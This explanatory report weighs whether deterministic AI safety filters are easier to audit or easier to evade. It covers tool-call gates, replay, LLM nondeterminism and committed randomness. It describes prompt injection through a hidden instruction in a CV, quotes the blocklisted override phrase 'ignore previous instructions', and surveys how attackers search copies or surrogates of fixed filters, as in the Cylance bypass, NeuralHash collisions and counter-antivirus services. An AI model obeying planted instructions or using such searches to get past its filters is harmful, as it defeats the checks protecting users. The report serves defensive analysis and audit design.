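# Deterministic safety filters: easier to audit or easier to evade?

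## What is a deterministic safety filter, and why is it disputed?

A safety filter inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or proposed actions, and allows or blocks them. Its decision on one input is a verdict, and a verdict that allows a harmful input is a miss. A deterministic safety filter returns the same verdict whenever it receives the same input under the same recorded conditions. This makes the filter's work easier to check afterwards, but it also means that a person who finds a miss can use it again and share it with others.

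### Three filters

The simplest filter is a keyword rule. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) includes code for a small gateway for a customer-support system, with a list of six forbidden strings, among them "ignore previous instructions". The code converts incoming text to lower case and blocks it if it contains any of the strings.

A learned classifier can screen chatbot messages without such a list. Its developers train a model on examples, the model scores each new message, and the filter blocks the message if the score crosses a threshold. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes "guard models" of this type, which are usually small and look for signs of attack that simpler filters might miss.

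An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to pursue a user's goal, rather than only producing text as a plain chatbot does. A tool call is the agent's structured request for outside software to do something, such as send an email or refund an order. A gate is a safety filter that checks tool calls before they reach the software. Díaz and colleagues describe a gate on purchases that blocks anything over $500 and asks the user to confirm anything from $100 to $500.

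AWS, Amazon's cloud division, made a product of this kind generally available in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product runs outside the agent's code and checks every tool call against written policies. The sample policy in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets one user, John, issue refunds, and denies anything that no policy expressly permits. The stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500. Anyone who reads the rule can see that it wrongly stops John from refunding exactly $500.

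Agents need gates largely because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read and the agent's model acts on them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in their CV for the recruiter's system to approve them. He doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection, because a large language model (LLM) has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. He advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards that don't use an LLM and that limit what the system can do.

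### What determinism is, and what it isn't

A deterministic filter's verdict depends only on the input, any recorded state, and the filter's version. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026), for example, defines a gate as a function of the tool's name, the call's arguments and the current contents of a database. The paper's airline gate could allow a cancellation on Monday and reject the identical request on Tuesday because the passenger had flown one leg in between. The gate is still deterministic, since anyone who restores Monday's database gets Monday's verdict.

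A randomised filter makes a new random choice for each verdict, so it may block an input once and allow it the next time. A keyed filter instead uses a secret key that stays the same from one verdict to the next. Suppose an operator has ten classifiers. A randomised filter would pick one at random for each message. A keyed filter would compute the choice from the message and the key, so the same message would always go to the same classifier, but only someone with the key could work out which one. A keyed filter therefore repeats its misses, as an ordinary deterministic filter does, but outsiders cannot predict them.

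A miss also needs a slightly broader definition for randomised filters. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, suggest that a deterministic system could count as protected once an attack stops causing harm, and a randomised one once the attack's chance of causing harm drops under a set limit.

Much writing on the subject uses "deterministic" for hand-written rules and "probabilistic" for learned classifiers. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, sort filters this way, and Díaz and colleagues call defences built on AI models non-deterministic. This usage blurs the difference between what a classifier's score means and how the filter reaches its answer. The score may express a probability, but comparing it with a threshold involves no chance. A trained model with fixed weights does arithmetic, so in principle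 the same input gives the same answer.

In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same input. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and at zero the model always takes the likeliest. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services vary even at zero. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains why. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the last digit. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to slightly more than 0.6 if the first two numbers are added first, and to 0.6 if the last two are. Servers process requests in batches and choose the order of addition to suit the batch. Another user's request arriving at the same moment can therefore change the last digit of a score, which is enough to change the answer when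 two options are nearly tied.

The effect is large enough to matter for filters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two LLM judges, models that grade other models' text, changed their verdict when a question was repeated. The rates were 13.3% and 13.9% at temperature 1, and 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) had a safety judge label byte-identical responses several times. The labels disagreed for 1 of 643 prompts in one set and 9 of 154 in another.

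This accidental variation is a poor substitute for designed randomness because it mostly affects borderline inputs. An input that a classifier scores as clearly harmless will keep passing, while an auditor loses repeatability on the borderline cases, where it would help most. Engineers can remove the variation, but doing so slows the model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports software that makes a served model repeatable with an average slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for an earlier version by Thinking Machines Lab. The software also accepts a seed with each request, a number that fixes the random draws, so that even output involving chance is the same on a second run.

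People also confuse determinism with being public, being unchanged over time, and being made of readable rules. For each of these four properties, the table gives a filter that has only that property, plus one that has all four.

| Filter | Deterministic | Public | Unchanged | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private classifier on repeatable software, retrained every week | Yes | No | No | No |
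| Downloadable classifier that samples its verdicts, updated every month | No | Yes | No | No |
| Private LLM judge, frozen at one version, on ordinary servers | No | No | Yes | No |
| Private rulebook, revised every week, that applies a random selection of its rules | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published refund limit that nobody edits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) re-ran judges frozen at a single version and at temperature zero, and they still changed verdicts. The number of items on which they gave inconsistent verdicts varied widely between judges, but the flip rate on those items was similar for all of them, at roughly 34–40%.

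Wibowo and Polyzos fault deterministic filters because static rules cannot take account of context and let disguised text through. This is a fair criticism of pattern lists, but it doesn't apply to determinism itself. A classifier that always gives the same result for the same text could avoid these problems, and making a pattern list skip entries at random would not fix them.

### Checkable decisions, reusable misses

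The first argument for deterministic filters is that they are easier to audit. If a filter's verdict depends only on recorded information, an auditor can run an old input through the old version and check whether the verdict is the same, which is known as replay. Reddy and colleagues call their gates "cheap, reproducible, and auditable", in contrast to an LLM judge, and Díaz and colleagues call deterministic rules "testable and auditable".

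Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, make the stronger claim that authorisation security requires deterministic enforcement outside the model. Authorisation security means that an action runs only if both the user and the context permit it. In their design, the model can only propose an action from a finite list. A separate checker, which contains no language model, looks up the user's identity and permissions and allows or denies the action. If the checker allows it, a trusted program carries it out. They prove that if the checker is correct and every action passes through it, nothing the model writes can cause a forbidden action.

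The proof follows almost directly from the design and depends mainly on the assumption that the checker is correct. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that the guarantee is limited, since a user who may send email can still send harmful email. Determinism may not be essential to the guarantee, because a checker that always denied forbidden actions but occasionally refused a permitted one at random would give the same guarantee. The design protects the system by preventing persuasive text from influencing the checker.

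One argument against deterministic filters is that an attack they miss will work on every attempt until somebody repairs the filter. Majumdar and Chavan build on a result by Vassilev that no fixed set of safeguards can stop every possible attack, and they model how long a miss can last. The model assumes that each round of testing has at least a 1% chance of finding any given miss, that every find leads to a working repair, and that no later update undoes an earlier one. Even then, the chance that a particular miss survives 100 rounds could be as high as 37%. For a filter that starts with 1,000 misses, the model requires 991 rounds to guarantee with 95% confidence that all of them are gone. Real repairs are often less dependable than the model assumes.

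Saboo and Dong's gateway illustrates both sides of the dispute. Their post opens with a sample attack in which a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund. Its wording differs by one word from a phrase on the forbidden list, and the printed code for checking prompts would allow it. Anyone auditing the code can find this gap without running it, but an attacker can also rely on the same message passing every time. Another rule in the gateway would still stop a plain $10,000 refund, because it blocks changes to the orders table that do not contain the order's price.

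### What the attacker can reach

How useful a consistently missed input is to an attacker depends on how they can find it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by what the attacker knows, from full knowledge of the system to almost none. For safety filters, it helps to distinguish four positions an attacker might be in.

An attacker with a copy of the filter can run an offline search, trying as many inputs as time allows without the defender noticing. If the filter is deterministic, an input that passes the copy will also pass the deployed filter, as long as the version and recorded state match.

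An attacker without a copy of the filter can build or download a surrogate, a model that stands in for it. NIST describes some attackers who train the surrogate on the filter's outputs and others who never query the filter. The method can work because models trained separately for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes, but the attacker can't be sure that a given input that fools the surrogate will also fool the filter.

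Some attackers see only a filter's "allow" or "block" decisions and must learn from live attempts. According to NIST, recent methods of attacking classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Determinism helps these attackers because an input that gets through once will get through again, whereas a randomised filter may have allowed it by chance. But the defender can cap the number of queries and look for the traces that live attempts leave. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries to get an attack right.

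The last type of attacker gets only one attempt, such as a fraudster whose account closes after one blocked payment. Attackers with this limit can have any kind of knowledge about the filter. One who has a copy of a deterministic filter can search it beforehand for an input that passes, then use that input in the real attempt. If the filter is instead randomised and blocks the chosen input 70% of the time, the attempt will probably fail.

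### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long planned for an attacker who knows how the system works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher system "should be able to be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble" (translation quoted in Park and Park, 2026, *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*). The modern version of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when everything about it except its key is known, because designs leak and a key is far easier to replace than a design.

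For a safety filter, the principle means assuming that the attacker has a copy. A deterministic filter without a key then has no secrets, so its security depends on its rules. An attacker who reads Amazon's sample policy learns only that John can make refunds below $500, which the policy is meant to permit, whereas a list of forbidden phrases shows which phrases to avoid, and David C notes that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack. Randomised filters are meant to keep the next draw unknown even after the design is public, and keyed filters are meant to keep the key unknown. Neither inherits the strength of a cipher. NIST observes that modern cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security, and that the widely used machine-learning algorithms lack such proofs.

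Researchers still disagree about whether secrecy helps in the meantime. Park and Park model well-meaning and malicious hackers who choose which systems to examine. Closed systems cost more to examine, and malicious hackers are more willing to bear that cost because they usually gain more from a flaw. With enough hackers, the first to find a flaw is more likely to report it if the system is open than if it is closed. The result assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems at no cost.

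Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion for image classifiers. They tested nine attacks across 181 models, some of them hardened against attack. Each attack was developed on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target. The attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both hardened or both ordinary. On a standard set of small images, attacks using ordinary surrogates reduced ordinary targets' accuracy by 49 percentage points more than attacks using the best hardened surrogate. For hardened targets, the advantage of a matching surrogate was about 5 points. Disclosing even whether a model is hardened can therefore help an attacker.

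The two results are compatible, because Park and Park assume someone will fix the flaw once a well-meaning hacker reports it. That is realistic for a payment rule with the wrong comparison sign, where one correction permanently solves the problem. It is much less realistic for a classifier that misses endless slight variations of an input, since a repair may block the reported version but still let similar ones through.

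## What does determinism give an auditor, and can a randomised filter match it?

Before anyone can repair a filter, they have to establish what it did. Suppose a customer-service agent refunded $450 in March, and in June an auditor asks why the filter allowed the payment. If the filter is deterministic, the auditor can find out by rerunning the decision, provided someone kept the right records.

### Replaying a verdict

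The records have to cover everything the verdict depended on. For the refund, that means the input (the tool call, its arguments and the user's identity), the state (the order's price and any earlier refunds), the version of the rules in force in March, and the verdict itself. The auditor loads the March rules and state, submits the call again and compares the two verdicts. A match shows that those rules allow that refund. A mismatch means the gate was running a different version, someone altered an entry, or the verdict depended on something nobody recorded. The auditor can then change one detail at a time to find out what would have reversed the verdict. If the limit is $500, raising the amount above it will reverse the approval, but changing the customer's name will have no effect.

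*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a gate for company agents that supports this kind of audit. Without using a language model, the gate allows an action, denies it, or sends it to a person for review. A rule can require evidence, such as an approved change ticket before an agent deploys software. The gate denies an action if any prohibition applies. Otherwise, it sends the action to review if a rule requires it, if required evidence is missing, or if no rule covers the action. It allows all other actions.

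According to Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, the gate returns the same decision, reasons and list of matching rules if the request, policy version, method of scoring evidence, acceptance threshold and evaluation time are all the same. Evaluation time matters because evidence can go out of date, so an action that the gate allowed in March might go to review if the auditor replayed it with June's date. They distinguish historical replay, which applies the policy in force at the time, from re-execution, which puts the old inputs through the current software. An auditor checking whether the March decision followed the March rules needs historical replay.

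The system can also produce a "counterfactual certificate" for a decision, listing changes that would have altered the outcome. In the published example, the gate allowed an action. Removing the minimum supporting evidence changed the decision to review, and sending secret data to an outside destination changed it to deny. The system runs each altered request through the same decision function, so the certificate shows what the gate would do. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards is not guaranteed to match the gate's behaviour. A company can test a draft policy the same way, by running old cases through it and listing the decisions that would change.

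### Records an auditor can trust

Replay doesn't help if someone has edited the records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how hard they are to alter unnoticed. The weakest is an ordinary database table, which anyone with access can change. An append-only log prevents deletion and reordering. In a hash-chained log, each entry also includes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks every later link. The strongest logs add digital signatures, which an outsider can verify without relying on the system that made the entries. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, whose gate also chains its records, warn that someone who controls the whole store can recompute the entire chain. The operator therefore has to sign the entries or keep the latest hash somewhere else.

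Keeping good records adds little delay. Aegis is a gate that checks each tool call before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Nian and colleagues report that it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 consecutive calls, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. They also report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

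Signatures can't supply information that the log never captured. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a certain field, and no relevant entry contains that field, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, if a tool may run only after the user approves, but the log omits approvals, compliance can't be checked from the log, however many other events it contains.

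Some actions may also have bypassed the gate. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, proposes that an agent's real-world effects should match the approved and executed entries in the log one to one. An auditor could then compare payments with the log to find suspected bypasses and possibly false entries. Replay alone would find neither, because it only re-examines decisions in the log. Metere also notes that two operators who apply the same written policy to the same log of requests will reach the same decisions, so an outside auditor can check a company's verdicts on separate equipment.

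### How much a test can settle

One replay shows what a deterministic filter does with an input, because every replay gives the same result. A randomised filter needs repeated runs. Suppose it allows a certain harmful message 1% of the time. The chance of seeing no miss in n runs is 0.99ⁿ, so an auditor who wants a 95% chance of seeing the miss needs 299 replays. For 1,000 recorded messages, that means 299,000 runs instead of 1,000.

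That figure applies when the auditor can only observe the filter from outside. If the filter picks one of ten classifiers at random and the auditor has access to all ten, the auditor can calculate the exact probability of a miss by running the message through each classifier once.

Rerunning a randomised filter, however many times, can't settle a dispute about a single decision. Suppose a filter should block a message 99% of the time, and the record shows that it allowed the message. An auditor who replays the message can confirm that the filter sometimes allows it, but can't tell whether the recorded result was due to chance or to an employee quietly switching the filter off.

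An auditor can use the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the miss rate when tests find no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance that n independent tests find no miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. An auditor who sees no misses in 300 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average miss rate is below about 1%.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues found no wrongly allowed actions in 60,000 synthetic cases, which by this formula would put the rate below 1 in 20,000. The formula only works if the test cases are independent draws from the traffic the gate will face. The researchers caution against treating their cases that way, because a program generated them in 30 batches, using much the same logic as the gate. The gate also wrongly allowed nothing in 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. The two human annotators thought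 it should withhold approval in only 70 of those, so the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/70, or about 4%.

Even a sound bound describes an average over the inputs in the test, and attackers don't pick their inputs at random. If a deterministic filter misses one harmful message in a million, a random test of 60,000 messages has a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet an attacker who knows a message it misses will succeed every time. A deterministic filter misses any given input either always or never, and the average doesn't show which inputs it misses. A randomised filter has the same problem, except that its miss rate for a single input can lie between 0 and 100%. The 60,000 cases included deliberate tricks, such as forged signatures and outdated evidence. None of them worked, but this puts no limit on how often an untried trick might succeed.

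### When a classifier fails its own replay

One replay is enough only if the filter gives the same answer every time. Rules that check database fields do, but a language model at temperature zero often doesn't, because its rounding varies with the other requests on the server. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model the same prompt about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (word fragments). At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

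A server gives the same outputs if it receives exactly the same set of requests again. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got identical results, which counts against the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. A filter's output can therefore depend on other customers' messages. An auditor would need those messages to replay a decision, and few operators would want to store them all.

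It is harder to say how often this changes a safety decision. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether three small models still refused the same harmful requests when the batch changed. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety responses. Kadadekar checked 63 candidate changes by hand and judged 17 to be real, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. In a wider test of 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%.

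*The Instability of Safety* reports much higher figures. At temperature zero, between 4.9% and 12% of 876 harmful prompts received more than one label over five runs, depending on the model. These figures count a prompt even if only one run differed, and they rely on an automatic judge that was itself inconsistent, so the gap between the two studies is probably smaller than it looks. Both studies measured models' own refusals, but if a filter varied at even the other study's lower rate, an audit of 10,000 verdicts would produce about 16 mismatches when nothing was wrong, and an auditor could easily miss an altered record among them.

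"Batch-invariant" software removes this variation by keeping the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. Kadadekar re-ran 55 of the responses that had seemed to change. On standard software 22 changed again, and on batch-invariant software none did. But *LLM-42* (2026) found that this software slows the server even for users who don't need repeatability. When one request out of 11 required it, throughput for the whole batch fell by 56%.

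Newer designs add less delay because they protect only the requests that need it. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) gives the protected request a fixed place and width in a fixed-size batch, so the chip does the additions for that request in the same order whatever the other requests contain. This took only 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, a standard programming library, and ran more than twice as fast as the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a popular program for serving models. *CoRun* (2026) also relies on scheduling and padding, but it processes each new prompt separately. When Qi and colleagues built a simple version of that approach, it took more than three times as long as ordinary batching.

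These guarantees hold only for a particular combination of hardware and software. On one type of Nvidia chip, Qi and colleagues found that the default software gave different answers even when a request ran alone. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that varying the number of chips, their type and the batch size changed one reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9%. *Vosti* (2026) adds that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough if the serving software splits up or stores the request differently between runs.

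An auditor's record of the filter's version therefore has to include the chips, drivers and serving software as well as the model. *EigenAI* (2026) describes an audit that uses this kind of record, for a service built on a cryptocurrency network. The auditor downloads a signed receipt, starts the exact software package and driver listed on it, reruns the request with the recorded seed, and compares a hash of the output with the one on the receipt.

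Filters that reason at length before giving a verdict will be the hardest to replay, because a tiny difference early in the reasoning can change everything that follows. A classifier that outputs a single score can diverge much less.

### Repeatable but wrong

Replaying a verdict doesn't show whether it was a good one. On the 150 legal scenarios, VeriWeave disagreed with the two human annotators 30 times, each time sending to review an action that both would have allowed. All 30 verdicts would replay perfectly. Gemma 4 31B, a language model running at temperature zero, disagreed with the annotators only four times, and it too allowed nothing that they would have stopped. Two other rule-based engines had the same error rate as VeriWeave, so the cause was probably the cautious policy that all three applied. Replay could have confirmed that the gates followed this policy, but human judgement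 was needed to show that it was too strict.

Learned classifiers are also hard to explain. VeriWeave's certificates are informative because the gate works from a few meaningful fields, such as where data is going. A text classifier has no such fields. An auditor may find a word whose removal reverses the classifier's verdict, but the word might have no connection to any rule a person would recognise.

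Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, showed that a repeatable verdict can be arbitrary. They trained the same toxic-language classifier 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published model. For 34% of the test posts, at least two of the 35 disagreed. Each version would give a post the same verdict every time, so an auditor who examined only the deployed version would not discover that another seed would have reversed some of its verdicts.

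The 34% figure overstates how much the seed matters in a typical case, because it includes posts on which only one of the 35 versions gave a different verdict. Two versions picked at random gave different verdicts on 8.3% of posts. The test posts were also difficult, with the published model right only 58–68% of the time on three of the four datasets, so everyday posts would probably produce fewer conflicts. Still, the versions sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on posts on which all the human annotators agreed, so ambiguous wording can't be the whole explanation. The rate of conflict also varied by target group, at about 35% for anti-LGBTQ posts and about 30% for posts attacking women or men.

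Gomez and colleagues compare the classifiers to judges who flip coins and argue that this randomness violates freedom of expression, because any restriction on speech should follow from a rule. The comparison fits the training of a classifier better than its use. The developer flips the coin once, by choosing a seed, and from then on everyone who posts the same text gets the same verdict. An auditor would have to retrain the classifier several times and compare the results to detect the seed's effect, which takes far more work than a replay.

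### Auditing a random draw

A randomised filter makes a random draw for every message, but its operator can still offer most of the benefits of replay by making the draws reproducible. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, studied a similar problem in government, where officials select travellers for searches and taxpayers for audits. Publishing the full selection process could help people evade it, and wouldn't reassure a traveller who suspected that an official had singled them out and called it chance. Kroll and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove "procedural regularity", which means that they announced a set of rules and applied it consistently.

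Publishing the code is not enough to prove this. In a post for the LSE, Kroll gives the example of a computerised lottery that takes its randomness from its surroundings, such as the time of day or mouse movements. A reviewer can confirm that the code makes a random choice, but can't recreate the conditions to confirm who should have won.

The solution is for the authority to commit to its randomness beforehand. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) describes a scheme for the TSA, the US airport security agency. The agency picks a secret number and publishes a commitment to it, such as a hash, which fixes the number without revealing it. Officials then roll dice, and the secret number and the roll together produce a key that determines which travellers to search. Once the agency reveals the secret number, anyone can redo the calculation. Travellers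 can't predict the result without the secret number, and the agency can't steer it because it committed to that number before the roll. Princeton CITP's *Accountable Algorithms* makes the general point that an algorithm "can be unpredictable yet still be accountable". It applies the same method to secret inputs such as a list of high-risk travellers, and an operator could likewise commit to a filter's secret rules.

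For a randomised safety filter, the procedure might run as follows.

1. Before the day starts, the operator picks a long random seed and publishes its hash. A public dice roll then supplies a second number.
2. The log gives each incoming request the next number in sequence.
3. The filter combines the seed, the dice roll and the request number to produce a draw between 0 and 1. The draws look random to anyone who doesn't have the seed.
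4. If the filter's design is to block a certain message 70% of the time, it blocks the message when the draw is below 0.7.
5. The next day, the operator reveals the seed. The auditor checks it against the published hash, recalculates the draws and replays each request once.

This reduces the 299 replays to one and also settles disputes about single cases. If the filter allowed the message, a draw of 0.73 means chance was responsible, while a draw of 0.41 means something else was. The request numbers have to run in an unbroken sequence, or a dishonest operator could skip to a number with a convenient draw.

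The draw is based on the request's number, which is new each time, so a repeated message gets a fresh draw. If the operator used the message's text instead, the same message would always get the same draw, making this a keyed filter. Leaving the text out also helps with counterfactual questions, because the auditor can alter the message, keep the original draw, and see which changes would have reversed the verdict. If the draw depended on the text, every altered word would bring a new draw, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the wording or the new draw had made the difference.

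Under this scheme nobody can check a verdict until the operator reveals the seed. Verifiable random functions, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, let people check it immediately. The operator publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. For each request, the secret key produces a draw and a short proof. Anyone with the public key can use the proof to check that this was the only draw the secret key could have produced for that request. The operator can release the proof with the verdict, and future draws stay unpredictable. The dice roll is still necessary, because otherwise the operator could try many keys and publish a convenient one.

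If the filter is itself a language model that samples its verdicts, sharing the seed doesn't remove the rounding differences. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that tolerates them. To choose a token at random, most serving software adds random noise to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. An auditor with the same seed can generate the same noise, so an honest operator's tokens should differ from the auditor's only because of rounding. In the paper's experiments, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. Where a token differs, the method measures how far its total falls below that of the auditor's token, then averages these gaps over many tokens. With 300 tokens, it could detect almost perfectly whether an operator had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of the model.

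A safety filter's verdict may be only one token long, so an auditor would have to pool hundreds of verdicts to use this method. That would expose a substituted model, but it couldn't verify a single borderline verdict. Karvonen and colleagues also tested a method in which the operator supplies compressed fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. It detected the compressed model from two tokens. However, it verifies only the calculations, so an operator could still cheat on the random draw.

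Kroll and colleagues' toolkit also includes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an operator prove it followed a procedure without disclosing the details. These are still far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 986 seconds of preparation.

Even a perfect proof that a random draw was honest doesn't justify using one. Two customers could send the same message on the same day, and the filter could block one and allow the other, with a valid proof that each draw was honest. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a policy good. Gomez and colleagues object more strongly. On their reading of human rights law, deciding by coin flip whether to restrict someone's speech is wrong even when the outcome happens to be correct.

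## How do attackers find inputs that a fixed filter lets through?

A deterministic filter's rules or weights determine its verdict on every possible input. As long as its version and recorded state stay the same, the harmful inputs it lets through also stay the same, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

An input that a fixed filter misses keeps working, so the attacker has to search for it only once. If the search takes S tests and the attacker uses the input n times, that is S/n tests per use. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, which is one test for every 100 emails. If the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 tests might be too many, since that is ten tests per account.

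Attackers often want text they can add to many different inputs to get them past a filter. A spammer looks for a list of words that will get any advertisement through, and someone attacking a chatbot's filter looks for text that works with many harmful questions. Determinism guarantees only that an exact copy of a missed input will pass again. The added text works on new inputs because it affects the filter in much the same way each time, and a little randomness in the verdicts wouldn't change that.

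A defender can respond by making the search more expensive, which raises S, or by ending the reuse sooner, which lowers n.

### Searching a copy of the filter

Attackers can get copies of any filter that runs on customers' own machines. CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product of this kind, used a neural network to decide whether a file was malicious. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber announced that they had worked out which properties of a file affected the network's decision, and that one simple kind of change made most known malware pass as harmless. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, while Cylance's own tests found 50%. Unskilled attackers could apply the change to any malware they had without rewriting it.

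BlackBerry (2019), Cylance's owner, denied that the bypass was universal and said it got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Within three days of the announcement, BlackBerry had corrected the scoring on its own servers, and it sent an update to customers' computers automatically. The repair added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few properties carried too much weight, and removed the properties that were easiest to manipulate.

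BlackBerry then asked a testing company, SE Labs, to try to get past the new version. SE Labs altered samples of common malware using Skylight's techniques and some others. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019), the product caught every variation. The post doesn't give the number of files tested, so readers can't calculate an upper limit on the miss rate. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular change and make similar ones harder to find, but thought the remaining properties "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". SE Labs' result is consistent with this view because it covers only the techniques SE Labs tried.

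The search for inputs that defeat a filter can begin soon after a copy of the filter becomes public, as it did with Apple's NeuralHash. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on iPhones for known child sexual abuse material. The system used NeuralHash to compute a perceptual hash of each photo, a short string of bits that stays the same, or nearly so, for pictures that look alike. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) describes how NeuralHash computes this string. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Fixed planes divide that space, and each bit records which side of one plane the point is on. Similar pictures produce nearby points, which usually lie on the same side of every plane.

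Apple's NeuralHash calculated a picture's hash on the phone, and its code was already present in iOS 14.3. On 18 August a GitHub user published what they said was a working version. Hours later, according to *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), someone else claimed a collision, meaning two different pictures with the same hash. A collision could make the filter flag an innocent picture. Early tests, summarised in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021), also found that some ordinary edits changed a picture's hash. The filter misses an edited picture if its new hash no longer matches the database.

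Apple replied that the published code was not the final version, and that it had designed the system with collisions in mind. A second, secret hash on Apple's servers would check flagged pictures before any person saw them. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that the second hash has to be secret as well as independent, since otherwise an attacker might make a picture that matched both. Running it on servers helps keep it secret, and Apple could replace it if it leaked. However, the second hash only guards against false matches, because it would not be run on pictures that the phone had failed to flag.

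Keeping the design private may not be enough either. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report collisions in NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA. Their "black-box" attacks did not depend on seeing inside the hash.

Criminals can also pay to test malware against copies of the filters. A counter-antivirus service runs a file through many antivirus programs and tells the customer which ones detect it, so the customer can keep changing the malware until none does. Legitimate scanning sites offer a similar check, but they share uploaded files with antivirus companies, so an attacker who tests there gives the defenders a sample. Scan4you, a counter-antivirus service that operated from at least 2009 until 2016, promised its users it would not share anything.

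The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes how some customers used the service. One tested malware that later stole about 40 million payment card numbers from shops and cost one retailer about $292 million. Another used Scan4you while developing Citadel, which infected more than 11 million computers, and built the service's checks directly into the Citadel toolkit. The court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. That figure doesn't show how much damage the same criminals would have done without private testing.

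AVCheck was a later service of the same type, and Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* calls it one of the largest in the world. On 27 May 2025, US authorities worked with Dutch and Finnish police to seize four domains and a server. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, the sites offered counter-antivirus checks, which criminals combine with "crypting", or using software to disguise malware. Dutch police also set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026 police at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport arrested a 33-year-old Dutch man suspected of running the service.

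Testing services such as AVCheck depend on repeatable verdicts, because a clean result is worth paying for only if the victim's antivirus program will treat the file as the service's copy did. An update to the victim's program can make the result outdated, which gives customers a reason to test again. Antivirus companies can't see the tests, but a shared service gathers evidence about many attackers in one place. Dutch police say their investigation produced key evidence on AVCheck's users as well as its administrators.

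### Searching a surrogate

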